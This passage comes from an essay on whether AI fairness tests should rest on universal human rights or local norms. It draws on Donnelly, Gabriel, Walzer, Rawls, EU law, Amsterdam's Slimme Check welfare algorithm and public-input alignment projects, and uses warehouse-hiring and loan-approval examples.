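| Anthropological | Every society has had human rights | False |
| Ontological | A single objective foundation supports them at all times | Implausible |

Donnelly also separates the concept of a right, which should be much the same everywhere, from how people interpret it, which can vary more, and how they put it into practice, which can vary most. For example, two countries could share the concept of equal treatment at work, differ over whether it covers hiring practices that harm women unintentionally, and use different courts to enforce it.

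The functional claim is the most useful one for fairness tests. Donnelly thinks markets and bureaucratic states have spread threats that older customs did not have to deal with. The warehouse's ranking tool is a good example. A village tradition may have had ways to protect a woman whom one employer turned away, such as a relative who could speak to him, but it has none against software that ranks her low at every warehouse that buys it. So the manager cannot assume that local custom already contains an adequate answer.

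Goodhart agrees with much of this but thinks that "relative universality" confuses matters. He thinks human rights are legitimate because they appeal to people who face domination, whether by officials, landowners, husbands or religious authorities, and not because they are universal. This suits the applicant better than Donnelly's account does, since her claim doesn't depend on the manager's tradition endorsing it. But people who hold power may find human rights much less appealing, so Goodhart needs a further reason to give the applicant's view more weight than theirs. Opposition to domination would be such a reason, but it is a moral principle and not just a fact about what people find appealing.

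International standards on night work have also changed. An International Labour Organization convention of 1948, the same year as the Universal Declaration, required states to keep women out of night work in industry. In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that France's ban on night work for women broke European equality law. An auditor who cited "the international standard" in 1950 might have sided with the manager. Donnelly can accept this change, since interpretations may vary over time as well as between places, but it is more awkward for anyone who treats the current list of rights as final.

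### Agreement for different reasons

An overlapping consensus is agreement on the same principles by people who accept them for different moral or religious reasons. The idea comes from John Rawls, who thought that people in a free society would go on disagreeing about the good life however well they reasoned. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that even if someone discovered the true morality, they could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. He concludes that designers should look for principles that people with different moralities can all accept.

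Each AI system could be aligned with the principles of justice of the society that uses it. Gabriel finds this attractive but gives three reasons for going further. First, some societies widely support oppressive practices. Second, even decent societies can come into conflict because their moral views differ. Third, AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions. The first reason assumes that some local principles are wrong, which a metaethical relativist would want to qualify, but the other two do not depend on that assumption.

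Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have helped to reduce suffering. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. In the 1990s, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor described Thai Buddhists who defended democracy and human rights through the Buddhist commitment to non-violence, without relying on Western ideas about the individual.

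Rawls distinguished such a consensus from a truce, which people keep only while it suits them. Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher who examines the obstacles to a global ethics of AI, suggests that states might agree on minimal rules simply to avoid a destructive conflict. Such a truce could be worth having, but it would protect the applicant less well. If her government had joined the women's convention only to please trading partners, it might lose interest once they stopped asking.

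Gabriel himself says that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. People broadly support rights not to be harmed, but these give designers little guidance about what a system should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe to individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of a machine. Companies and governments have also written ethics codes, and Gabriel notes that companies produced the largest share of the 84 codes that Goffi also discusses. People who may lose jobs or loans because of AI had little part in writing them.

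### The case for fairness research

Gabriel later made a fuller case with three AI researchers, including Prabhakaran and Mitchell. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) argues that fairness researchers usually rely on values they never state, and that human rights would give them an explicit starting point with support in many cultures. It cites a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, few of which explained why the bias was harmful or to whom. An auditor who starts from human rights has to explain whose rights are affected and how. If software removes more posts written in one dialect than in another, for example, the auditor would report the difference in error rates and also that speakers of the first dialect have less freedom of expression than other people.

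Starting from the Universal Declaration would also have widened the list of groups, because Article 2 gives language and religion the same standing as race and sex. The article also includes "social origin" and "birth", which would have led an auditor to consider caste. Because the list does not depend on one country's laws, it can help identify groups that those laws leave unprotected.

Prabhakaran and colleagues consider four objections to a human rights framework. One is that it leaves out collective goods and the distribution of wealth, and another is that it leaves out animals and the rest of nature. They answer that respecting human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

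Cultural relativists object to using human rights as a common standard. They argue that moral norms differ, so what one society regards as a violation may be lawful in another, and that Western ideas should not bind the rest of the world. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply with Donnelly's idea of relative universality, which holds that human rights are a minimal response to threats that people in all modern societies face, and that each society can build on them. This is a good answer to the claim that cultures have too little in common, but a metaethical relativist could accept all of it and still say that the rights bind only societies whose moralities include them.

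The remaining objection is that human rights are a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that Western states and charities have sometimes used them for political ends. Coeckelbergh gives the current example of the United States and the European Union talking about human rights as part of their competition with China. But anti-colonial movements and opponents of authoritarian governments have used the same rights, and people from the global South helped to build the institutions that enforce them. The drafting committee for the Universal Declaration included members from China, Chile, Lebanon and India. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate to the UN commission that prepared the text, had "all men" in the first article changed to "all human beings".

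That history weakens the charge but does not remove it. In 1948 most of Africa was under colonial rule, so most Africans had no government of their own to vote on the declaration. The newly independent states did take part in the two covenants of 1966 that turned it into binding law, and they could have rejected the earlier text if they had found it foreign. The charge is now stronger against those who choose which violations to condemn than against the rights themselves.

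### Asian values and cultural excuses

Asian governments made the best-known political challenge to universal human rights in the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, before a world conference on human rights in Vienna. They accepted that human rights are universal "in nature" but wanted other countries to consider national and regional circumstances and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, was the most prominent defender of the related idea of "Asian values", which put family, community and social order before individual liberty.

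A poor country may reasonably spend its limited resources on food and schools before improving its courts, and a society may give family obligations more weight than Americans do without violating anyone's rights. Donnelly's scheme allows both. This argument for local differences is serious, but it is weaker as a defence of discrimination, since the Bangkok Declaration itself called for eradicating all forms of discrimination against women.

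The governments did not speak for everyone in Asia. More than a hundred Asian and Pacific campaign groups met in the same city and declared that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that undermine universally accepted rights, including those of women. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied to Lee that the Confucian thinker Mencius had said the people could remove a bad king. Carnegie Council's *Constructing Human Rights in the Age of Globalization* (2003) also points to significant dissent from universal rights in the West, particularly in the United States.

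Pak-Hang Wong discusses the same problem for AI in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). People with bad intentions can use culture to escape an ethical demand by claiming that the local culture lacks the value in question, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. A government that wanted to watch its citizens with face recognition could easily make both claims.

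Wong criticises supporters of the human rights approach for neglecting culture, and does not conclude that human rights should simply override it. Coeckelbergh summarises the worry that people interpret rights differently and that cultures that emphasise the collective may give little importance to individual rights. Wong argues that the approach needs cultural values for philosophical as well as practical reasons. Without an account of culture's proper role, someone applying human rights cannot distinguish a genuine cultural difference from an excuse.

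If the warehouse manager says that local families do not want women to work at night, he should be able to explain why some women apply anyway, and he should be willing to let an auditor ask them in private. If he appeals to custom only when it saves the company the cost of a bus, he is probably making an excuse. Even a sincere appeal can fail, because a sincerely held custom can still violate people's rights. Human rights law also protects culture directly, through the right to take part in cultural life, and Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, treat such rights as a matter for AI governance. A people that wants to keep its ceremonies out of a chatbot's training data can therefore argue for this on human rights grounds.

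### Rights and relationships

Some critics object that rights start from separate individuals making claims. Ubuntu, a family of ideas from southern Africa, instead starts from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Under such an ethic, as Gabriel describes it, AI should promote mutual recognition and maintain the bonds between people.

Demographic parity and equalized odds are calculated from individual outcomes. In a relational audit, the auditor might also check whether the warehouse has replaced a supervisor whom applicants could talk to, and whether the ranking sets neighbours against each other. A system that shortlists groups equally could still fail on those grounds.

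It is less clear that applying ubuntu would lead to a different verdict on the exclusion itself. Shutting women out of paid work denies them a form of membership in the community, which seems wrong under an ethic based on relationships. The applicant's mother could answer that night work damages relationships at home. Ubuntu does not obviously settle their argument, nor does an appeal to individual choice settle it for someone who gives family duty more weight.

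Ubuntu and human rights can be compatible. In a paper on AI summarised by Wright (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi presents ubuntu as a human rights framework. South Africa's Constitutional Court drew on ubuntu when it abolished the death penalty in 1995. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights bans discrimination, and it also sets out rights of whole peoples and duties of individuals to their families. These examples fit Gabriel's idea of a consensus with several foundations. They also show that a regional tradition can both interpret the common list and add to it.

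### Thinner alternatives

If human rights contain too much for everyone to accept, a shorter list might win wider agreement. The American philosopher Michael Walzer proposed one in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He recalled watching marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about Czech politics but understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. He could have marched with them, but he would have had no such standing in their later debates about how to organise schools or health care.

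Walzer calls the morality that societies share "thin" and thinks it consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, deceit, torture and tyranny. People learn a full local morality first and notice the overlap when a crisis abroad reveals it, so thin morality is not a foundation on which each society builds.

Distribution belongs mainly to the local part. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer held that a society is just if it distributes goods according to its members' shared understanding of them. He applied this to an imaginary Indian village whose inhabitants all accept caste. A visitor may try to persuade them that their beliefs are false, but justice does not require anyone to redesign the village against their shared understandings. This is about the strongest statement of localism by a philosopher who also believes in a universal minimum. The argument depends heavily on the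 understandings being shared. Dalits have organised against caste for generations, so that condition does not hold in India, and the applicant's complaint suggests that it does not hold in the warehouse town.

The philosopher Sissela Bok reached a similar list in *Common Values* (1995) by asking which values any group needs to survive. She found three kinds: duties of mutual support and reciprocity, limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, and some basic fairness in settling disputes. People have often applied these values only within their own group. Bok hoped they could extend them to outsiders and use them as a basis for discussing more ambitious values.

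Either list would condemn a warehouse that told women the tool ignores sex when it does not, because that is deceit, but neither clearly condemns an openly announced policy of hiring only men. Societies with reciprocity and laws against murder have survived for centuries while keeping women out of most jobs. A list short enough for nearly everyone to accept therefore barely addresses discrimination, the subject of a fairness test. That seems a good reason to use human rights as the minimal standard, though doing so makes the claim of universal agreement harder to defend.

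### Agreement on words

People may endorse the same right but mean different things by it. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) finds recurring themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy in a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from several regions. Younas grants that people may reach fairness through equal rights, Confucian harmony or divine justice in Islam, and he regards the result as a mosaic that cultures are making together.

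The evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Younas relies on his own reading of the database's keywords, and he notes that many of the frameworks cite or echo one another, so they are not a hundred independent opinions.

An overlapping consensus allows people to hold a principle for different reasons, but disagreement about what the principle means weakens the consensus. Gabriel points out that two people can both want AI to be fair even though one means only that a procedure should be free of bias and the other also cares who gains and loses from it. They would disagree about a lender that applies the same accurate cut-off to everyone and refuses most applicants from a poor district.

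The word "dignity" has the same problem. *The Alignment of Values* compares several jurisdictions and concludes that human dignity can be a universal foundation for governing AI. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* argues that the word has too many meanings to be used carelessly. It traces the word to Western philosophy and Christianity and notes that it is interpreted differently elsewhere. Coeckelbergh mentions that people have appealed to dignity both for and against robots that care for the elderly. Applying a principle to specific cases is the way to find out whether people agree on it.

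### What a right to non-discrimination decides

In 1989 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the 1966 covenants, defined discrimination as a distinction on a ground such as sex or birth that has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. It does not count a difference in treatment as discrimination if the criteria are "reasonable and objective" and the aim is legitimate. Prabhakaran and colleagues similarly condemn a system that treats people worse because of race or gender "without due cause".

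A tool that deducts points from women, or one that rejects anyone with a Dalit surname, fails immediately because it has no reasonable criterion for doing so. Custom cannot be that criterion, because Article 5 of the women's convention obliges states to work to change customs based on the idea that either sex is inferior or on stereotyped roles. The human rights standard therefore gives the auditor a definite answer here, opposite to the localist's.

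It can also apply to systems whose designers never mentioned sex. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes an investigation of job advertisements on Facebook. The advertisers had not targeted men or women, but in France women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teacher advertisements and 6% of the audience for mechanic advertisements. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both found discrimination in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and argued that its system shows advertisements to the people most likely to be interested. That prediction may be accurate, but women who never see an advertisement for a mechanic's job cannot show interest in it.

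The right gives much less guidance about the lender that approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate in hiring should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. B's approval rate is only two-fifths of A's, so if a court applied that rule to loans, the lender would have to justify the gap. It would say that it needs borrowers who repay, and that approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups. The court might accept this, but it might also ask whether the lender could have counted the farmers who pay after the harvest, which would have been just as good for business and less harmful to B.

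That argument does not require anyone to choose demographic parity or equalized odds as the meaning of equality. Unequal selection rates raise a suspicion of discrimination, which accurate prediction may answer. A court could find that a lender has a legitimate aim in equalizing its error rates or its approval rates, or that using a different cut-off for each group is itself discrimination. Human rights treaties also leave open whether to use quotas. They allow temporary measures to help groups that have suffered discrimination, so they are compatible with India's quotas, known as reservations, but they do not require American universities to adopt similar ones.

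Countries also disagree over whether an unintended effect is enough to count as discrimination. European law covers such cases as indirect discrimination. In the United States, the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give them low priority. So the content of the right varies even among wealthy democracies and, in the United States, from one administration to the next.

Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* sees this flexibility as a strength. Judges have spent decades deciding when fairness means treating people alike and when it means treating them differently, and AI ethicists often ignore their work. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration is a shortcut that does not solve the problem. Both seem right about different things. An auditor can learn from the case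 law which justifications have failed before, but a judge deciding whether a lender's aim outweighs a borrower's loss still needs ethical reasons.

### How law divides the common from the local

UNESCO's member states, then numbering 193, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Chatham House notes that respect for human rights and human dignity comes first among the recommendation's values. Under the recommendation, everyone who develops or uses AI should safeguard fairness and non-discrimination in line with international law, while taking account of the needs of different cultural systems and language groups. It also states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it gives no formula for fairness and isn't binding. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and has given notice that it will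 leave again at the end of December 2026.

The European Court of Human Rights has a more developed method, the doctrine of the "margin of appreciation". National authorities have some discretion in applying the European Convention on Human Rights, and the court reviews whether they have gone too far. In *Handyside* (1976), it allowed Britain to ban a book for schoolchildren that was on sale in other European countries, because it found no uniform European conception of morals. The doctrine has been in the convention's preamble since 2021.

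The margin is much narrower for discrimination by sex. Konstantin Markin, a Russian serviceman with three children, asked for the parental leave available to servicewomen. Russia refused, citing in part the special role of mothers. In 2012 the court ruled for Markin, holding that a country's traditions and prevailing social attitudes do not justify treating the sexes differently. If the warehouse were in a convention state, the manager's appeal to custom would probably fail for the same reason, although his choice between two defensible error rates might fall within the margin. Relativists can fairly ask who decided where the margin narrows. The court often looks for a consensus among European states, so its standard becomes stricter as more of them change their laws. Such a consensus can justify a rule for states that joined the system, but it is a weak reason for applying the rule in Asia.

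The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans a few practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring. For high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. A hiring tool developed in Sweden may therefore need different data for use in Portugal, but the same ban on discrimination applies in both countries.

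Technical standards will supply the details. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it acknowledges that a system cannot optimise every fairness measure at once. A provider starts from the EU Charter's list of prohibited grounds of discrimination, which is common to the whole Union, and works out which groups are at risk. The standard leaves the choice of fairness measure to the provider, who must justify the choice for each risk and set the tolerated error before testing.

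But the draft leaves the choice to the company, not to local culture. Napolitano objects that the people the system ranks have no right to know in advance which measure the company chose or why. Portuguese applicants would have no more say over the Swedish firm's measure than the applicant in the warehouse town has over her tool. Whoever builds the product can fill a gap in a universal standard, and a localist has as much reason as a universalist to dislike that.

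Binding rules are rarer outside Europe. The Asia-Europe Foundation's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Europe's laws with Asia, where governments have hesitated to adopt region-wide rules and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has issued a guide. Companies have not made up for the lack of binding rules. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and also spoke to AI companies. None of the companies reported evaluating harms in many countries at once, and only some had explicitly linked their policies to human rights. Most model evaluations measured general performance or social bias without connecting the scores to human rights.

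### Human rights and the three relativisms

Descriptive relativism threatens human rights only to the extent that they rest on agreement. The experiments on luck and merit found large differences between countries, but those differences concern how much inequality to accept, which human rights mostly leave open. Few governments openly defend excluding people from work because of sex or birth. Their citizens may not share this position, since a government can ratify a treaty that most of them have never heard of. There is probably a real consensus against the worst forms of discrimination, but agreement about other forms is probably weaker than the number of ratifications suggests.

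Human rights are compatible with metaethical relativism. A relativist can say that a ban on sex discrimination is true relative to every morality that includes it, and that most now do. Donnelly and Gabriel deliberately avoid the question of ultimate foundations so that people who answer it differently can still agree. The drawback is that consensus gives no binding reason to a society that sincerely rejects the ban and whose members would still reject it after full reflection. David Wong's requirement of reciprocity or Copp's basic needs might supply such a reason when the exclusion is serious, and an objectivist would say that the applicant has the right regardless of what anyone has agreed.

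Normative relativism conflicts directly with human rights, because it requires the auditor to judge the manager by local standards or leave him alone. The case for human rights is much stronger here. Normative relativism, like the anthropologists' 1947 statement, itself relies on a universal duty. Most governments have also accepted outside scrutiny by joining the treaties, and local people, including the applicant, may be asking for it. Where a country's constitution bans discrimination, an auditor who judged by local standards might reach the same verdict as one who applied human rights.

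None of this entitles outsiders to use force or economic pressure. Even if every right on the list were beyond dispute, the Asian governments' complaint about aid would still deserve an answer, since cutting a poor country's aid can hurt the women it is meant to help. An auditor can report that the ranking discriminates, and the software firm can refuse to sell it, without asking a foreign government to punish the town.

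## Procedures that a relativist also needs

An auditor who regards human rights as a foreign standard could judge the warehouse's ranking tool by the town's norms alone. To apply those norms correctly, the auditor would still have to find out what they are, check whether the tool follows them, and deal with people who say it doesn't. Some procedures may therefore bind relativists as much as universalists.

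Proposals for fairer AI often call for five procedures that a relativist might also need: measuring accurately for every group affected, keeping to the standards a community professes, disclosing the norm and who chose it, giving those affected a say, and letting people contest a decision or refuse the system. If an auditor could skip one of these and still apply the community's norms correctly, the case for it depends on a further moral premise, which a relativist may not accept.

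### Accurate measurement

Suppose the borrowers in the lending example are farmers who live where everyone accepts payment after the harvest as repayment of a debt. A lender that records them as defaulters for paying then has misapplied the local norm, and an auditor who relied on the lender's records would not notice.

The auditor also has to measure the norm itself. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of how well models judge what is culturally appropriate in six Asia-Pacific locations, warns that if the raters have similar backgrounds, the "correct" answers will reflect that subgroup's biases rather than a regional consensus. A study of the town's views on night work that asked only men would have this fault. Norms also change over time, so the answers need updating.

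Another mistake is to measure the wrong part of a system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score families when someone reports possible child abuse. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite an independent study of how often the county investigated black and white children. It found that the software alone would have produced a 20% disparity, which staff reduced to 9% by using their judgement. An auditor who tested only the software would have overstated the disparity that families faced.

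A relativist needs accurate figures for whatever the local norm makes relevant, but this doesn't mean an auditor must measure every group. If a town held that only men's claims to night work mattered, an auditor could apply that norm perfectly without counting any women. The auditor has a duty to find out what happens to everyone only if we also assume that everyone's losses count.

### Consistency with professed standards

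If the warehouse claims to hire on merit and its tool ranks a woman below an equally qualified man, the auditor can call the tool biased without appealing to an outside norm. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rulers who persistently ignore their own published rules fail to create a legal system at all. Likewise, an auditor cannot test a tool against a norm that the manager follows only when it suits him.

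Amsterdam stopped a project on roughly these grounds. Its Slimme Check ("Smart Check") algorithm selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the project history on openresearch.amsterdam, the evaluation of a 2023 pilot could not determine whether the model discriminated. The alderman in charge ended development because the city could not be certain that the tool met the condition that it not discriminate unintentionally.

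But a community can become consistent by changing what it professes. The warehouse could fix the tool, or it could stop claiming to hire on merit and advertise for men. A relativist may also doubt that professed standards are the real ones, since governments write some of them for foreign readers. Velleman would look instead at how people ordinarily think and act. Localists do need consistency, because nobody can apply a standard and its opposite at once, but consistency protects the applicant only as far as the town's own standards do.

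### Disclosure of the norm and its author

Relativists have more reason than universalists to name the standard they used. To a relativist, the statement "the lender passed its fairness test" is incomplete until the auditor adds whose test it was, just as a claim about motion in Harman's analogy is incomplete without a frame of reference. A complete report might specify that the lender's board chose equal true positive rates, a tolerance of five percentage points, and a rule that payment after the harvest counts as repayment. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes similar records for AI systems in public spaces, which would show how decision-makers chose and revised their objectives and thresholds.

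Many developers disclose much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification of how models should behave from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a public reference point that people can use to criticise the company's approach.

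A published document may still be useless to the people affected. One expert interviewed by Oguine and colleagues described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew whether it would rain. Nobody could explain, and the farmers became uneasy about sharing their data.

A localist could object that correct application doesn't require publicity, since a council of elders might apply custom accurately for generations without writing it down. The Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud until activists got it banned in court (Vervloesem 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). The secrecy did not prove that SyRI misapplied the government's criteria, but it made any misapplication hard for outsiders to detect. The auditor has to know the norm and who chose it, but a duty to tell the people whom the system judges depends on the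 premise that those with power owe them reasons.

### A say for the people affected

If the norm belongs to a community, the manager's account of it is only one piece of evidence. Dissenters like the applicant can show that the custom is contested. A localist who consulted only employers would be applying employers' norms rather than the community's.

Language models are a poor substitute for asking people. *DOCKET* (2026) linked 42.3 million public comments to proposed US federal regulations and asked models how the regulations should change. The models' comments sounded authentic but mostly repeated points that government and industry had made. They rarely included what trade unions, campaigners or individuals had said, and telling a model to adopt a persona did not help.

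However, consulting people doesn't necessarily give them power. An anonymous survey could establish the town's norms while leaving every decision to the manager. So localists need evidence from all parts of a community, including dissenters, but they need a further argument for giving each person equal influence.

### Contesting and refusing

If a lender wrongly records a farmer as a defaulter, the farmer is likely to notice the mistake before an auditor does. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes checking whether the people affected know how to challenge the decision, can get an impartial review without long delay, and receive reasons and a remedy that fit the "publicly declared terms". Those terms could be local.

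The lender could instead look for mistakes by rechecking a random sample of decisions. This would find common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If one decision in 200 is wrong, a sample of 100 has only about a 39% chance of including a mistake. Appeals are therefore very useful for applying local norms correctly, but not strictly necessary.

A community may hold that no machine should rank people at all. A localist can follow that norm only by not using the tool, because adjusting the ranking to local tastes would still violate it. Barcomb and colleagues point out that cities adopt predictive tools that influence policing whether or not residents consent. Localism supports a community's right to refuse such tools, but it doesn't automatically support an individual's right to do so, because the community's norms may require everyone to accept them.

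### A society that rejects equal voice

Public reasons, equal influence and individual appeals all reflect the idea that people count equally and that those in authority must answer to them. Many liberals find this obvious, but members of a society that gives authority to elders or clergy may not. They could see an auditor who demands an equal say for every applicant as another foreigner imposing values.

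Writers who want to avoid Western domination often make the same assumption. Younas wants traditions to create AI ethics together "on equal terms". Pandey and Saxena observe that much writing on participation assumes a liberal-democratic state that is accountable to its citizens. Dalits dealing with welfare systems linked to India's biometric identity scheme, for example, do not experience the state that way.

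*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) answers the objection with a moral standard drawn from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser's principle of "parity of participation", which holds that people should be able to take part in social life as peers. A group that wants others to recognise its practices must show that those practices do not subordinate its own members. This standard gives the applicant a strong claim, but it is openly anti-relativist, and a society that rejects equality has no reason to accept it. People are also supposed to judge through dialogue whether parity exists, and those who lack it start that dialogue at a disadvantage.

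John Rawls asked for less in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He described a hierarchical society that liberals should tolerate, although its members are not equal citizens. Its rulers consult each person through a group, allow dissent and give objections a serious reply. Rawls suggested that where a society has oppressed some of its members, most of their representatives could come from that group. On this model, the warehouse would have to hear women's complaints through other women and answer them, but it would not have to give them a vote, and a harsher hierarchy could reject even the duty to hear and answer complaints.

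A localist can defend part of the requirement without appealing to equality. "People here accept the hierarchy" is a factual claim, and the people at the bottom have the most to fear from denying it. An auditor cannot confirm it by asking those at the top. Even in a society that rejects equal voice, the auditor therefore needs safe, private interviews with those who have the least power. This is a good argument for hearing dissenters but not for giving them influence, and it fails against a relativist who defines the local norm as whatever the elders decree.

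H. L. A. Hart similarly argued against Fuller that principles for carrying out a purpose well are not moral merely because they work, since a poisoner has such principles too. Careful measurement and quick correction of errors could help the warehouse exclude women more efficiently. A relativist who wants to prevent that has to add something, such as Wong's requirement of reciprocity.

### Public bodies that consulted residents

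Before its pilot, Amsterdam presented Slimme Check to a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected that using age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, that the loss of privacy was out of proportion to the few irregularities the tool might find, and that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms. The developers removed some variables and ran the pilot anyway.

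The city abandoned the tool more than a year later, for reasons that overlapped with the council's. The city's project history gives citizen participation a "crucial role", but the developers had treated advice to stop as advice on how to improve the tool.

Pandey and Saxena think this is common. They read 22 documents about three American cases and argue that official records include comments that fit administrative categories but leave out more basic objections, such as demands not to use a system at all. Allegheny County reported six community meetings about its child abuse software. It said it had consulted staff, service providers, campaigners and a judge, but named no affected families. In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract without public input, and the city council later renewed it despite organised opposition. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a vote on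 new surveillance technology, except in urgent circumstances, which the police define.

Residents of Oakland, California, won more say, because the city council must consider a civilian privacy commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that officials had withheld documents the commission requested.

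Three cases and two researchers' interpretations of official wording can't show how often records leave out dissent. Amsterdam's history, for one, plainly records the advice to stop. But the Oakland case suggests that consultation has more effect when officials cannot lawfully act without it.

### Indigenous control of data

Some Indigenous peoples claim authority at an earlier stage, over the data itself. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under CARE, a people governs data about itself as a group, so a dataset that anyone may download can still violate that people's authority. First Nations in Canada have their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession, which *From Autonomy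 to Sovereignty* (2026) describes as complementary to CARE.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language while keeping control of the recordings it used. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days. It turned down an American company that wanted to buy this kind of data.

Most communities have much less bargaining power. *Global AI cultures* (Natale, Biggio and Arora, 2025) notes that some Indigenous communities in Latin America and the Pacific may not want companies to train models on their data, and that much of the global South can do little to contest policies made elsewhere. Collective control also does not settle who speaks for a community, so a dissenter may have no more say over a tribal authority's decision than over a company's.

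### Public input into the rules for models

AI companies have tried asking the public which principles their models should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained a model on such principles. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that a representative group of Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which produced a list of 75 principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, or better. Public input therefore need not make a model worse, although the participants all came from one country.

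OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible replies to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec. OpenAI considered changes based on the disagreements, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI made the decisions itself and did not check its final proposals with the participants.

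Summarising public input can also remove dissent. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published criteria that the same participants wrote or rated for individual questions. One question came from an imaginary manager who thought women too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. The full list included criteria for both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The condensed list dropped both and kept four compatible criteria, including a warning about legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed lists often reflect participants' dominant views. A localist would need the full list to see where people disagreed.

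Open processes also have to deal with sabotage. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens keep revising the rules for a national AI model. In its tests, the rules stayed stable even when half the citizens were malevolent, as long as well-intentioned people held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee. In practice, someone would have to judge who is well-intentioned, and a person who attacks a popular custom can easily look like a saboteur.

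### The loan case in two stages

An auditor could combine fixed procedures with local choice by testing the lender in two stages. In the first stage, the lender must keep accurate records for groups A and B, follow its own stated policy, disclose its fairness standard, listen to borrowers from both groups and correct mistakes. Someone who accepts human rights would add a ban on unjustified discrimination. In the second stage, a local assembly decides whatever the first stage leaves open.

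The first stage reveals the 150 farmers in B who would pay in full after the harvest. The lender must record them as late payers, but the assembly decides whether late payment counts as repayment. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports that workshops at the microlender Kiva began by asking which idea of fairness would help borrowers most while burdening lenders most. The assembly could begin with the same question. Counting late payment as repayment is one candidate, since it helps the farmers but leaves the lender short of cash until the harvest.

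Suppose the assembly counts it. The lender now approves 80% of the people in A who would repay but only 54% of those in B, and the assembly must decide whether this gap of 26 percentage points is acceptable. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people without AI training write 47 fairness criteria for a credit model. Most of the tolerances these people set were between 0 and 20%, so people like them would probably reject the gap.

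If the assembly requires equal true positive rates, the lender could ask applicants when they sell their crops and approve another 90 of the farmers. That would bring approvals to 280 of the 350 people in B who would repay, or 80%, the same as in A. Only 10 of its 290 borrowers in B would default, so precision would be about 97% in B and 80% in A, and the assembly would give up predictive parity. Another town might have insisted on prompt payment, and the first stage would have allowed that too.

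The two stages can conflict over data. Half of Luo and colleagues' participants thought the model should not use certain facts about people. One asked about gender and foreign worker status, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?" If the assembly agreed and banned any record of who belongs to A or B, nobody could calculate the 80% and the 54%, so the lender could not meet the first stage's requirement to measure both groups.

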